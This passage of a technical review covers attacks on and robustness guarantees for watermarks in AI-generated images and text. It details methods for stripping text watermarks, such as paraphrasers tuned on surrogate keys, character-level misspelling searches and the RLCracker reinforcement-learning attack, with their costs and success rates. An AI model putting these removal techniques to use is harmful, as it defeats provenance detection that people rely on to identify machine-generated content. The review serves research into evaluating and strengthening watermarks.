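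Quality is harder to judge for regeneration attacks. Images regenerated with the FLUX model were among the best in the benchmark when software rated each image by itself, but they differed noticeably from the originals.

One attack, guided by a model trained to judge images, broke nearly every watermark at a similar, moderate level of distortion. The exception was DCT CAISS, an older keyed method that spreads its signal over many frequencies. Gesny and Giboulot likewise found that an attack guided by such a model had no effect on Broken Arrows. DCT CAISS and Broken Arrows are both hand-designed, which suggests that this kind of attack exploits something neural watermarks have in common.

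Message length also affects the scores. A longer message can contain more errors and still be very unlikely to match by chance. The 30-bit HiDDeN was detected 82% of the time at a false positive rate of 10%, but only 1% of the time at a rate of 1 in 100 million, where all 30 bits have to match. METR has ten bits, so even a perfect match happens by chance once in 1,024 tries. Matching bits therefore cannot achieve the benchmark's 0.01% false positive rate for METR, which makes METR's results hard to interpret.

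Attacks are also less effective on larger images. For 24 watermarks added to finished images, average detection after an attack rose from 59% on images of 299 by 299 pixels to 73% on images of about 2,040 by 1,300. Most decoders shrink large images before reading them, which averages out some of the attacker's changes. Regeneration weakened much less on large images than attacks that only smooth the pixels did, because it replaces the picture's content.

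Abud and colleagues count a watermark as detected only when the decoded message closely matches the original, so an attack that fully inverts the message counts as removing the watermark. One of their attacks reads a StegaStamp message, inverts it and embeds it again. A provider whose detector is two-sided, meaning it also flags unusually poor matches, would catch this, so the benchmark may understate StegaStamp's robustness.

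The scores for other watermarks are probably too high. Abud and colleagues acknowledge that they did not cover attacks fully tailored to a particular watermark, which surrogate keys make possible. For example, Tree-Ring withstood the ordinary edits that Lukas and colleagues tried, but when they optimised against a surrogate key, changes of two brightness levels removed the watermark from about 95% of images. Gaussian Shading and MaXsive did well against regeneration attacks in WARP, but those attacks were not optimised against either method's detector.

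## Attacks on text watermarks learned by rewarding successful rewrites

Attackers who use surrogate keys against image watermarks can follow the gradient of an imitation detector, because they can change pixels by small amounts, such as making one 1% brighter. This does not work on text, because each token either stays the same or becomes a different token, so the green count changes only by whole numbers.

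An attacker could adjust a paraphrasing model's continuous parameters, but the model draws each token at random. A slight change in its probabilities usually produces the same text, so no gradient passes from the detector's score back through the draw to the parameters. The detector may have no gradient either, since green-list detectors use a hash function, which turns similar inputs into unrelated numbers. Trying every rewrite is impractical, because a 200-token passage with only two choices for each token has about 10⁶⁰ versions.

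An attacker can get a gradient by replacing the detector with a neural network, but that gradient is not useful for choosing edits. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Character-Level Perturbations Disrupt LLM Watermarks*, trained networks to predict the scores of five text watermarks, then used the gradients to choose which tokens to edit. For each watermark, these attacks evaded the real detector on fewer than 5% of texts. The networks reacted strongly to a few tokens that had little effect on the real score.

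### Learning from labelled rewrites

Diaa and colleagues avoid the problem by using the detector only as a judge. The attacker watermarks text with surrogate keys, has a paraphrasing model rewrite each text several times and labels the results. A rewrite is a success if it clears the quality threshold and the detector, run with the surrogate key, no longer flags it. Every other rewrite is a failure. Preference optimisation then trains the model to make successes more likely and failures less likely. For a marked text x with a successful rewrite y⁺ and a failed one y⁻, training widens the gap

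log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)]

Here π is the probability the model now gives a rewrite, and π₀ is the probability it gave that rewrite before training. If training doubles the probability of the successful rewrite and halves the probability of the failed one, the gap is log 4, or about 1.4. The gap has a gradient because the probability of a fixed text changes smoothly with the model's parameters. The detector only supplies labels, so it can be any procedure that gives an answer.

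A rewrite must meet both conditions to succeed, so the training is closer to the joint condition in the definition of (ε, δ)-robustness than to the objective Diaa and colleagues state, which is the sum of p-value and quality.

Training with many random surrogate keys teaches the model only habits that help whatever the key, such as reusing fewer of the original's phrases. The effects of preferring one word to another cancel out across keys, because "vast" may be red and "huge" green under one key and the reverse under another.

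### A small attacker against larger models

Diaa and colleagues tested four watermarks. The first uses green lists, and the second uses Gumbel-max sampling. The third turns tokens into bits and uses the key to choose each bit. The fourth puts the vocabulary in a secret order and uses a keyed number to pick a token from it. The attacker had no marked samples from the provider and no access to the detector, which flagged text with a p-value below 0.01.

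In the main test, the provider's model had 13 billion parameters and the attacker's had 7 billion. The evasion rate was at least 96.6% for all four watermarking methods when the attacker had trained on the method the provider used, and at least 94.3% when the attacker had trained on a different one. Complete removal would give about 99%. Preparing the attack took less than seven hours on one graphics processor and cost less than $10.

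The next test used a provider's model with 70 billion parameters and the Gumbel-max watermark. A language model graded quality on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Evasion rate | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping words, synonyms or contractions | under 20% | – |
| Untuned 7-billion-parameter paraphraser | 61.8% | – |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 86.1% | 0.837 |
| The 7-billion-parameter paraphraser, tuned on the bit-based watermark | 90.9% | 0.853 |
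| The same paraphraser, tuned on the secret-order watermark | 97.6% | 0.845 |
| A different 7-billion-parameter model, tuned on the Gumbel-max watermark | 97.3% | 0.846 |

Ordinary paraphrasing already removed the watermark from most texts, and tuning removed it from most of the rest. Knowing the provider's method made no visible difference here, since the best attack trained on another watermark did as well as the attack trained on the provider's.

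Repeated paraphrasing without feedback is a poor substitute for tuning. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) tests watermarks that a model adds by following instructions in its prompt. For one watermark, the area under the detector's ROC curve fell from 0.999 to 0.897 after one paraphrase, rose to 0.962 after a second and fell to 0.872 after a third.

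An attacker with the provider's private key or detector does not need to train a paraphraser. In *OpenMarkX* (2025), such an attacker generated eight rewrites of each 200-token passage and kept the one with the lowest score. At a nominal false positive rate of 1%, the detector found none of the texts with the paper's own watermark and 3% of those with a green-list watermark. The tuned paraphrasers evaded detection almost as well without the key, although the two studies used different models and texts.

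### A faint signal remains

The tuned paraphrasers do not remove the watermark completely. If the provider tolerates a false positive rate of 10%, the evasion rate falls to 80% for the green-list watermark and 77% for Gumbel-max, whereas unmarked text would pass 90% of the time. On green-list texts of about 500 tokens, Diaa and colleagues found a typical p-value of 0.4 after the tuned attack and 0.10 after the untuned one, compared with the 0.5 that unmarked text would give.

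These p-values correspond to z-scores of about 0.25 for tuned rewrites and 1.28 for untuned ones. If the signal per token stays constant, z grows with the square root of the length. The p-value of a typical untuned rewrite would then fall below the 0.01 threshold at about 1,650 tokens, and that of a tuned one only at about 42,000. A single essay is therefore safe from detection, but a provider that pooled many rewrites from one account, all marked with the same key, might still find the signal.

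Strengthening the green-list watermark helped very little. Doubling the constant added to green tokens' scores, from 4 to 8, lowered the quality of the marked text from 0.95 to 0.71 but reduced the tuned attack's evasion rate only from 97% to 96%. (The paper appears to have swapped the column headings for this test, because as printed, untouched marked text would evade detection 95% of the time.)

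### What the quality grades miss

The main grade rates a rewrite as an answer to the original prompt, so it cannot detect content lost from the watermarked text. The tuned paraphrasers tend to shorten texts slightly, which Diaa and colleagues attribute to an objective that does not penalise brevity. One of their published examples is a comic story about a scholar who cannot get a paper accepted. The tuned model cut it from about 510 tokens to 297, dropping her attempts to bribe the editors' assistants and her cat's role. This was also one of the attack's rare failures, since the detector still found the watermark.

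Other measures favour the tuned model. Its rewrites were closer to unmarked answers than the untuned model's on Mauve, which compares the overall distribution of two sets of texts (0.42 against 0.17, where higher is closer). The results were also consistent when a second language model graded the texts. But no people rated them, and the reported evasion rates do not show how many rewrites kept all the original content.

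### Why an attack on one watermark works on others

Diaa and colleagues suggest that their attacks transfer because all the watermarks they tested act on tokens. A paraphraser can therefore learn general strategies: avoid repeating the original token sequences, choose replacements that reduce quality only slightly, and change enough of the text to evade detection under most keys. Consistent with this, their tuned model shared fewer token sequences with the watermarked text than its untuned version, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o.

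A narrower explanation fits the main experiment equally well. All four watermarks were set to use the preceding three tokens and the key, so the signal at any position survives only if four consecutive tokens survive. If a paraphrase keeps half the tokens at random, only 1/2⁴, or about 6%, of positions keep their signal. With one preceding token the share would be 25%, and with a fixed green list it would be 50%. If this explanation is right, an attack should transfer well between watermarks that depend on several preceding tokens and less well to those that depend on one or none, even though they all act on tokens.

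Carmona and colleagues tested a paraphraser that Diaa and colleagues had tuned on Unigram, a watermark with one fixed green list, on several other watermarks. The table shows how much of the detector's advantage over guessing remained after paraphrasing text from OPT-1.3B, measured by the area under the ROC curve. The ordinary paraphraser is an existing model built to evade detectors of machine-generated text.

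| Watermark | What selects the favoured tokens, besides the key | After ordinary paraphraser | After tuned paraphraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW-4 | Several preceding tokens | 21% | 7% |
| DiPmark | Several preceding tokens | 21% | 9% |
| SynthID-Text | Several preceding tokens | 43% | 34% |
| KGW-1 | One preceding token | 82% | 63% |
| SIR | Meaning of the preceding text | 76% | 77% |
| Unigram | Nothing | 92% | 85% |

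The tuned paraphraser did worst against the watermark it had trained on. Acting on tokens cannot alone explain the transfer, because all six watermarks do so. The number of preceding tokens each watermark uses predicts most of their ranking by ease of removal. The ordinary paraphraser produced nearly the same ranking, which suggests that much of the transfer reflects how easily any paraphrase removes each watermark. Tuning also helped less on text from a second model, Mistral-7B, where the ordinary paraphraser removed more of DiPmark and SynthID-Text than the tuned one.

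Although the Unigram detector keeps 85% of its advantage, it would find only about 39% of the rewrites at a false positive rate of 1% if the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread. The 85% result conflicts with the tests by Diaa and colleagues, in which the tuned paraphrasers lowered a typical Unigram score from about 5 to about −1, well below any sensible threshold. One possible reason is that Carmona and colleagues put unmarked texts through the same paraphraser and compared the two groups. If the paraphraser lowered every score by the same amount, the groups would remain easy to tell apart, but a provider with a fixed threshold would miss the marked texts.

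### Watermarks in the meaning of sentences

If the tuned attacks succeed by breaking up token sequences, they should do less damage to watermarks that don't depend on exact words. SemStamp and similar schemes use a sentence encoder, a network that turns each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The key marks some regions of this space of meanings as valid, and the provider generates candidate sentences until one falls in a valid region. Replacing "huge" with "vast" usually leaves a sentence in the same region.

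Neither Carmona and colleagues nor Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum tried the tuned paraphrasers on these sentence-level watermarks, so the prediction remains untested in their work. Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum instead gave the attacker the new objective of moving each sentence's meaning, as measured by a public encoder, as far as possible from the original. The attacker needs no training or surrogate keys. In SemStamp, only a quarter of the regions are valid, so a sentence that lands in a random region loses its mark three times out of four.

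The next table gives success rates at a false positive rate of 5%, counting only rewrites that kept at least 90% of the content. Each figure is for the most successful setting tested.

| Watermark | Paraphrasing sentence by sentence | Paraphrasing the whole text | Moving the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemStamp | 11.9% | 39.7% | 47.9% |
| k-SemStamp | 5.2% | 30.3% | 33.3% |
| PMark | 2.8% | 26.9% | 46.1% |
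| SAMark | 15.6% | 18.7% | 32.6% |
| k-SwordStamp | 3.3% | 4.5% | 10.8% |

Whole-text attacks do better because they can also merge, split and reorder sentences. The detector then checks different units from those the provider marked, or checks them against the wrong regions. Carmona and colleagues completely erased the SemStamp and k-SemStamp watermarks by interfering only with sentence boundaries. The figures for SAMark partly reflect a weak detector, which misses 13.8% of unaltered marked texts.

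These rates are lower than the 96.6% for token watermarks, but that figure did not require rewrites to keep 90% of the content. The lower rates also come from a search with a fixed objective, and a paraphraser trained on successful rewrites might do better. Training one against SemStamp would be harder than training one against green lists, because SemStamp treats its encoder as secret, so the attacker would need a substitute encoder as well as surrogate keys. New designs are still commonly tested against fixed paraphrasers. *AliMark* (2026), which presents another sentence-level watermark, uses four, two that work sentence by sentence and two that rewrite the whole text.

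### A learned stand-in for the watermark

Surrogate keys are useful only to an attacker who knows some watermarking method to practise on. Huang, Pu and Wan (2024), in *B⁴*, assume an attacker who knows only that a watermark exists but can collect many answers from the provider's model. They look for a distribution Q over rewrites:

maximise KL(Q ‖ P_w) subject to KL(Q ‖ P_f) ≤ ε

P_w is the distribution of the watermarked model's output, and P_f is a distribution that favours texts with the same meaning as the original. The attacker wants rewrites that are as unlike watermarked text as possible while remaining within a distance ε of faithful paraphrases. This resembles maximising evasion subject to a quality floor, with KL divergence replacing both the p-value and the quality score. The solution is

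Q(y) ∝ P_f(y)^(1/(1 − λ)) × P_w(y)^(−λ/(1 − λ))

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and increases with ε. Take λ = 0.5, which makes Q proportional to P_f² / P_w. If two synonyms are equally likely in a paraphrase but the watermarked model prefers the first by 80% to 20%, Q reverses the preference and chooses the second 80% of the time.

The attacker does not know either distribution, so an ordinary paraphrasing model stands in for P_f, and a small model trained on 200,000 of the provider's answers stands in for P_w. Collecting those answers would have cost about $90 at the time. Training on 100,000 answers was enough for the small model to learn the watermark so well that its own output was almost perfectly distinguishable from unmarked text.

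The objective can also reward differences from watermarked text that are unrelated to the watermark. Ordinary phrasing is common in watermarked text, so a rewrite can score higher by using odd wording. Huang and colleagues partly correct for this by ignoring tokens whose probabilities barely changed while the small model was learning.

They attacked four watermarks on three models and compared the area under the detector's ROC curve at fixed minimum levels of similarity to the original. Their method did better than three untuned paraphrasing methods in 23 of 24 comparisons. For a green-list watermark on a 70-billion-parameter model, with a minimum similarity of 0.70, their method reduced the area to 0.49, leaving the detector no better than guessing, while the best alternative reduced it to 0.67. With a minimum similarity of 0.80, the figures were 0.66 and 0.77. The Gumbel-max watermark was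 harder to remove, with an area of 0.76 even at a minimum similarity of 0.65, perhaps because its pattern is harder for a small model to learn.

The paper's headline improvement of up to 68.13% in attack success is the relative reduction in this area from 0.84, for the weakest alternative, to 0.27. An area of 0.27 means the attack overshot, since its rewrites usually scored lower than unmarked text. This happened with a fixed green list, where the small model could learn which words to avoid.

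### Searching over single characters

Zhang and colleagues minimise the share of tokens edited while requiring that the text evade detection. Their attacker does not know the watermarking method and changes single characters instead of whole words. A misspelt word is no longer in the model's vocabulary, so the tokeniser splits it into several tokens. If the green list depends on one preceding token, replacing a word affects the scores of two tokens, while changing a character inside it can affect four.

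When the attacker had no access to the detector and edited 10% of the tokens at random, character changes defeated a green-list watermark on about 22% of texts. Replacing words with synonyms defeated it on 2% or 14%, depending on the model that wrote the text.

A second attacker, who could query the detector and see its scores, trained an imitation detector and used it to search, without gradients, for the most damaging places to edit. On 100-token texts with at most ten tokens edited, this search succeeded on 65% to 66% of texts, averaged over five watermarks. Choosing the best of ten random attempts succeeded on about 44%, searching over word replacements on 39%, and a step-by-step search adapted from *Watermarks in the Sand* on 26% to 31%.

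The attack needs few queries per text but many in total. Training the best imitation detector took 50,000 queries for each watermark, and every query had to return a score. A provider could therefore make this attack much harder by limiting queries or returning only yes or no.

The success rates also depend heavily on the detection threshold. After random character edits to 10% of tokens, the area under the ROC curve still averaged 0.98, so the detectors could separate most of the edited texts from unmarked ones. Zhang and colleagues used the thresholds that each watermark's designers recommended, so the five watermarks may have had different false positive rates.

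Fifteen readers rated edited texts lower than untouched watermarked text. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average rating was 2.63 for untouched text, 2.48 after paraphrasing, 2.24 after random character changes and 1.26 after random word replacements.

A provider could also clean up the text before running the detector, for example by correcting its spelling. Zhang and colleagues tested four such defences against an attacker who knew which one the provider used and chose edits to survive it. The attack still succeeded on 63% to 70% of texts. They argue, without proving it, that some edit will always get past any fixed defence. They do not report how well the defences work against an attacker who has not prepared for them.

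## Guarantees that no small change removes a watermark

An attack that works shows that the best attack is at least that good. A robustness certificate bounds the best attack from the other side: it is a proof that no attack within a stated limit succeeds. For a marked text or image x and a limit R, it has the form

the detector flags every y whose distance from x is at most R

The condition puts no restriction on the attacker, so it holds even for one who has the watermark key and unlimited computing power. Beyond R, an attack may or may not exist.

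### Counting edits

The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2023) proves an edit-distance guarantee for Unigram, the watermark with one fixed green list. If the detector flags a text, it also flags every version within a certain number of edits, and that number depends on how far the text's z-score is above the threshold.

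Suppose half the vocabulary is green, the detection threshold is z = 4, and a 200-token text contains 150 green tokens. Its score is 50 / 7.07 = 7.07. Replacing a green token with a red one lowers the green count by one and leaves the expected count at 100. An insertion or deletion lowers the score only about half as much, because it also changes the length of the text. After 21 replacements, z is 29 / 7.07 = 4.10, and the 22nd lowers it to 3.96. An attacker who only inserted red tokens would need 39 of them, and one who only deleted green tokens would need 52. The detector therefore flags every text within 21 edits of the original, in any mixture. This limit is exact for an attacker who knows the green list, since 22 replacements are enough to avoid detection.

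Counting directly is safer here than using Zhao and colleagues' printed general formula, which gives a limit of 34 edits for this text. The formula appears to omit the factor √(g(1 − g)) from the z-score. Restoring that factor gives a limit of 17 edits, which is correct but lower than necessary.

If the green list depends on the preceding token, one edit can change the colour of two tokens, and the limit in the example falls from 21 edits to 10. If it depends on the preceding three tokens, the limit is 5. Longer texts can withstand edits to a larger share of their tokens. A 1,000-token text that is also 75% green can withstand 186 edits, or 18.6% of its length, compared with 10.5% for the shorter text.

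The guarantee is stated in token edits, but an attacker can change single characters. Zhang and colleagues showed that a misspelling can split one token into several. A misspelling that turns one token into three counts as three edits (one replacement and two insertions), so a guarantee against 21 edits covers only seven such misspellings. Eleven could be enough to evade the detector if all the new tokens were red.

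### Later guarantees for text

Some later work states the limit on edits as a share of the text's length. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) calls a watermark robust if, for some γ above zero, the detector flags every text whose edit distance from a watermarked text is at most γ times the length of the longer of the two. The definition allows any positive γ, even one that permits only a single edit per thousand tokens, so a claim of robustness in this sense means little without the value of γ.

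Wang and Shang's scheme builds on the one in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, which takes its random numbers from a long secret sequence instead of computing them from the preceding tokens. The detector searches for the best alignment between the text and the sequence, allowing for gaps, so the text after an inserted word can still be matched. However, a fixed sequence yields few different answers to the same prompt, and the alignment is slow. Wang and Shang replace the single sequence with a network of states in which each state can lead to several others. The number of possible answers then grows exponentially with length, and detection time no longer grows with the square of the block size.

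Other designs are meant to survive edits while remaining undetectable to anyone without the key. Wang and Shang object to the assumptions behind two of them. One design treats the language model as a channel that flips bits independently at random, and the other needs a vocabulary that grows with the size of the key.

ChainMark, which Li-Chen and Kim presented in 2026, divides the vocabulary into secret groups and forces some tokens to follow a fixed order of groups. They prove a robustness threshold of 1 − 1/√2, or about 29.3%, for texts of any length. Replacing that share of tokens at random would also leave half of all neighbouring pairs intact, since 0.707² = 0.5. If the threshold comes from this calculation, it assumes random replacements. An attacker who spaced the replacements out would break two pairs with each one and could break half the pairs by changing only 25% of the tokens.

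### Certifying images with random noise

The worst edit is easy to find when a detector counts green tokens, but much harder to find for a neural image detector, which may have blind spots anywhere. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses randomised smoothing, which changes the detector so that its robustness can be proved. The method makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise to each and decodes them all. The detector flags the image if the median share of correctly decoded message bits across the copies is at least 83%.

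Adding noise turns one image into a cloud of noisy images. If an attacker changes the original only slightly, the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so the share of noisy copies that decode badly cannot rise by much. To succeed, the attacker has to raise that share to about half. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise and Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. No change of length less than R can remove the watermark if

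share of noisy copies that score below the threshold ≤ Φ(−R/s)

When the added noise has a standard deviation of s = 0.1, at most 15.9% of the noisy copies may fail if the guarantee is to cover changes up to R = 0.1. This limit falls to 2.3% for R = 0.2 and 0.13% for R = 0.3. The guarantee holds against an attacker who knows the message, the encoder, the decoder and the smoothing process.

Jiang and colleagues use 10,000 noisy copies to estimate, with 99.9% confidence, how often decoding fails. Even if every copy decodes correctly, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.07%, so the largest limit they can certify at this noise level is about R = 0.32.

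A change of length 0.32 is very small. The test images measured 128 by 128 pixels, with three colour values per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. At that size, the change corresponds to about 57 decibels, only slightly more distortion than rounding the values to save an 8-bit file. Brightening the whole image by one level out of 255 is a change of length 0.87, far outside the limit. On an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, a length of 0.32 corresponds to about 75 decibels, so the same certificate allows even less change per pixel.

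Stronger noise would raise the limit in proportion, but the decoder would then have to extract the message from noisier images. Jiang and colleagues found that certified robustness was best at a moderate noise level. Training their HiDDeN-based encoder and decoder with noisy images also improved it considerably.

The noisy readings can be combined in several ways. One method certifies each bit separately, which can lose information about whether bits fail in the same copy. Suppose 24 of 30 bits always decode correctly, and the other six each fail in 5% of the copies but never two at once. At R = 0.2, a bit may fail in at most 2.3% of copies, so this method certifies only 24 bits, or 80%, and the image misses the 83% threshold. Yet every copy has at least 29 correct bits. Another method accounts for this by taking the median, across copies, of the share of correct bits, and it gave the best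 certificates in the experiments.

Jiang and colleagues summarise results over many images with a certified false negative rate, the share of marked images whose certificate does not reach a given R. No attack within R can have a higher evasion rate, apart from the small chance of error in the estimates. Smoothing also helped against attacks they ran. As JPEG compression grew heavier, the ordinary detector's miss rate rose to 25%, while the smoothed detector's stayed close to zero.

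### The adaptive robustness radius

A certificate can also set a limit on the shift it covers in the whole distribution of outputs. *RLCracker* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the adaptive robustness radius of a text watermark as the smallest such shift that defeats the detector when the attacker may also choose the paraphraser's instructions and parameters. Nobody can check every paraphrase of a text, so the paper replaces the set of paraphrases with a KL ball, the set of all distributions of texts within a given KL divergence of a starting distribution.

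Let P be the starting distribution, which depends on the instructions c and the parameters θ, and let f be the detector's score. For one choice of c and θ, the radius is

r(c, θ) = smallest KL(Q ‖ P) for which the average of f under Q is at most τ

where Q is the distribution after the attack and τ is the detection threshold. The radius of the watermark is the smallest r(c, θ) over all the instructions and parameters open to the attacker.

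Huang and colleagues derive a lower bound on r by assuming that the scores are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme scores are no more likely than under a normal distribution of suitable width. If μ is the average score under P, the assumption states that for every λ

log E_P[exp(−λ(f − μ))] ≤ λ²σ²/2

A standard inequality relates averages under two distributions. For any function g, the average of g under Q is at most KL(Q ‖ P) + log E_P[exp(g)]. Setting g = −λ(f − μ), applying the assumption and dividing by a positive λ gives

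μ − E_Q[f] ≤ KL(Q ‖ P)/λ + λσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 KL(Q ‖ P))/σ, where it equals σ√(2 KL(Q ‖ P)). An attacker who wants to bring the average down to τ must make the left-hand side at least μ − τ. The shift therefore has to satisfy

KL(Q ‖ P) ≥ (μ − τ)² / (2σ²)

With an average score of 6, a threshold of 4 and σ = 1, the bound is 2² / 2 = 2 nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. Over 200 tokens, that is 0.01 nats per token, about the divergence between an even choice of two synonyms and a 57–43 one. If one synonym is green and the other red, shifting the choice this far towards red at every position removes about 14 green tokens, or two standard deviations, which lowers the average score from 6 to 4.

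### What the bound leaves open

The bound limits how far the average score can fall, but an attacker only needs individual texts to evade detection. Suppose scores under P are normally distributed with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, and texts scoring below 4 evade detection. Under P, 2.3% of texts already do. An attacker could make these texts more likely until they are half the output. The new distribution diverges from P by 1.21 nats, within the limit of 2, and its average score is 4.84, which satisfies the bound even though half the texts evade detection. With the full 2 nats, the evasion rate could reach about 69%.

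Huang and colleagues also state a bound for individual texts, but this example contradicts it. At 1.21 nats, their formula would allow an evasion rate of at most 45%. Their proof applies the inequality for the average of g as if it also held for the average of exp(g). A valid bound compares the evasion rate p after the shift with the rate p₀ before it:

KL(Q ‖ P) ≥ p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))

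The theorem does not establish the claim in the paper's first version that choosing better instructions and parameters can substantially reduce the radius, because a lower bound can shrink while the radius stays the same. Suppose the threshold is 4 and a paraphraser's outputs score either 5 or 7 with equal probability. The average is 6 and the bound is 2 nats, but the true radius is infinite because no reweighting of these outputs can bring the average down to 4. If the attacker retrains the paraphraser so that the scores are 4.5 or 6.5, the bound falls to 1.1 nats and the radius is still infinite. Huang and colleagues do, however, identify two cases in which the radius itself can fall. The radius is zero when the average score drops to the threshold, and it equals the bound when the scores are exactly normal.

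They also prove that the radius cannot grow when the attacker gains more options. This holds for any watermark and any detector, because enlarging a set cannot raise its minimum. It does not show how much the extra options reduce the radius, if at all.

The radius is measured from a starting point that depends on the attacker, so a small radius does not mean that a small change to the marked text removes the watermark. A paraphraser that already evades detection on average has a radius of zero, even if it changes every word. So does one that answers every request with unrelated text, unless the permitted instructions exclude it.

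### Testing the trained attack

The experiments with RLCracker are stronger evidence of the watermarks' weakness than the theorem is. The attack uses reinforcement learning to train a paraphraser, rewarding fluent text that keeps the original's meaning but differs in word choice from a plain paraphrase of the marked text. The reward does not include the detector's score. For each watermark, the attacker trained on 100 marked texts of about 500 tokens each.

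Huang and colleagues tested five attack models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on ten watermarks. A rewrite succeeded if it evaded detection and scored above 0.7 for similarity in meaning. In the best-known result, a 3-billion-parameter model succeeded on 98.5% of 1,500-token texts watermarked with Unigram. GPT-4o, a much larger model given only a simple request to paraphrase, succeeded on 6.75%. The table shows both models' success rates, in per cent, on six watermarks.

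| Watermark | GPT-4o, 500 tokens | RLCracker, 500 tokens | GPT-4o, 1,500 tokens | RLCracker, 1,500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWD | 71.0 | 93.3 | 10.3 | 73.0 |
| SWEET | 81.5 | 95.3 | 20.5 | 71.5 |
| X-SIR | 77.3 | 89.8 | 50.3 | 66.5 |
| Unigram | 49.8 | 78.5 | 6.75 | 98.5 |
| KGW-selfhash | 86.8 | 89.8 | 61.8 | 77.0 |
| PF | 78.0 | 79.5 | 49.3 | 77.8 |

Training helped in every case, but the result for long Unigram texts was an outlier. On 500-token texts with the PF watermark, the trained model was barely better than GPT-4o.

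The Unigram result is also odd because a longer text contains more of the signal and should be harder to clean. For the other five watermarks, the trained model did worse on the longer texts. Larger attack models did no better on long Unigram texts, with success rates of 87.5% at 0.6 billion parameters and 63.8% at 4 billion. One possible explanation is that the model learned to avoid the key's green words, since the training and test texts had the same key and Unigram's green list never changes. When Huang and colleagues trained on texts with four different keys, success fell by at most five percentage points, but they report this test only for EWD, SWEET and PF, not for Unigram.

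SIRA, the attack by Cheng and colleagues, removed the watermark from 88% of long Unigram texts, but it removed the watermark and kept the meaning in only 0.5%, because its rewrites had an average similarity of 0.47. RLCracker's rewrites averaged 0.92.

The description of the attacker's access to the detector has changed between versions. The first version, from September 2025, specifies "zero access to the detector", as does the abstract of *RLCracker* on the website of the machine learning conference ICML, which accepted the paper for 2026. A later abstract under the same new title, reproduced by the paper catalogue Wizwand, specifies "limited access to the detector". The first version already gave reason for caution about zero access, because its results depended heavily on how the researchers weighted the parts of the reward, and they tested different weights by measuring how many watermarks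 the attack removed. An attacker would need the detector or a surrogate key to do the same. Both newer abstracts also soften the theoretical claim to a reduction in an approximation of the radius.

In the results listed with the later abstract, Huang and colleagues report success rates of 63.3% against SemStamp and 75.5% against k-SemStamp on 500-token texts. Both schemes embed the watermark in the meaning of sentences. These rates are higher than those of Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum's attacks, but they are not directly comparable because the two studies measured preserved content differently.

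### Why paraphrases fall outside the limits

RLCracker's success against Unigram is consistent with Unigram's certificate. A paraphrase that keeps half the tokens of a 200-token text in place can be about 100 edits from the original, but the certificate in the worked example covers only up to 21. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting a text with an unwatermarked model can involve many edits and still preserve the meaning.

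Unigram often survives such rewrites anyway, but the certificate can't be used to predict how often. At a false positive rate of 1%, Zhao and colleagues' detector identified every unaltered 200-token text. After ChatGPT paraphrased the texts, the detector identified 87% of the continuations of Wikipedia articles and 44% of the answers to Reddit questions.

The other measures of distance have the same problem. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel can change thousands of pixel values without any visible effect. For distributions of text, a paraphraser that reverses an 80–20 preference between two synonyms uses 0.83 nats, so three independent reversals exceed a limit of 2 nats.

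Certificates with small limits can still be useful. Gesny and Giboulot's gradient search defeated neural image detectors with changes of close to 60 decibels. A certificate that reached 57 decibels on images of the same size would rule out such attacks. The attacker would then have to make larger changes, such as cropping or regenerating the image.

A certificate against paraphrase would have to cover every rewrite that keeps the meaning, however many words it changes. One approach would be to measure distance in meaning with a sentence encoder and certify that no text within a given distance evades detection. This guarantee would not cover some paraphrases if the encoder placed sentences that readers consider equivalent far apart, because an attacker could replace one with another and leave the certified region. The certificate would also have to limit the evasion rate for individual texts,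 because an attacker who can produce many rewrites needs only one that evades detection.

The set of rewrites that a guarantee covers must also be limited to texts close to the original. Otherwise it would include equally good answers from people who never saw the watermarked text, and a detector with a low false positive rate cannot flag those.

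## The proof that strong watermarking is impossible, and its tests

A robustness certificate covers only changes within a stated limit. *Watermarks in the Sand* calls a watermark with this kind of protection weak. At a minimum, a weak watermark survives copying and pasting, which is enough to keep AI text out of training data or to trace an exact copy. A strong watermark is one that no attacker with realistic computing power could remove without badly damaging the content. The paper proves that strong watermarks cannot exist if attackers have two particular abilities, even when the provider keeps the key and the detector secret.

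### Two abilities and a graph of good answers

The attacker has a prompt x and a marked answer y, but not the key, and need not know which watermarking method the provider uses. They succeed if they find another answer, y′, that the detector does not flag and that is at least as good, so that Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y).

To check their own work, the attacker needs a quality oracle. In cryptography, an oracle is a black box that answers queries, and this one returns Q for any answer. It only has to recognise quality up to the level of the provider's model. The researchers argue that grading is usually easier than writing, so a model that can write a good answer should also be able to recognise one. The attacker could even use the watermarked model as the grader.

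The attacker needs a perturbation oracle to get from one answer to another. The oracle makes a small random change, such as replacing a few words, and must preserve quality with at least a fixed probability, ε_pert. This probability can be low because the attacker discards changes that lower quality.

The two oracles together define a graph. Each point is an answer at least as good as the original, and an arrow connects two answers if one small change can turn the first into the second. The attacker walks randomly through this graph, making a proposed change only if it preserves the quality.

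The theorem has three formal conditions:

- For any fixed answer, the chance over random keys that the detector flags it is at most ε_pos, the false positive rate.
- The perturbation oracle preserves quality with probability at least ε_pert.
- The graph is irreducible, which means that a path of good answers leads from every good answer to every other, and aperiodic, which means that the walk does not return to its starting point in a fixed rhythm. This has to hold for every quality floor above a certain level.

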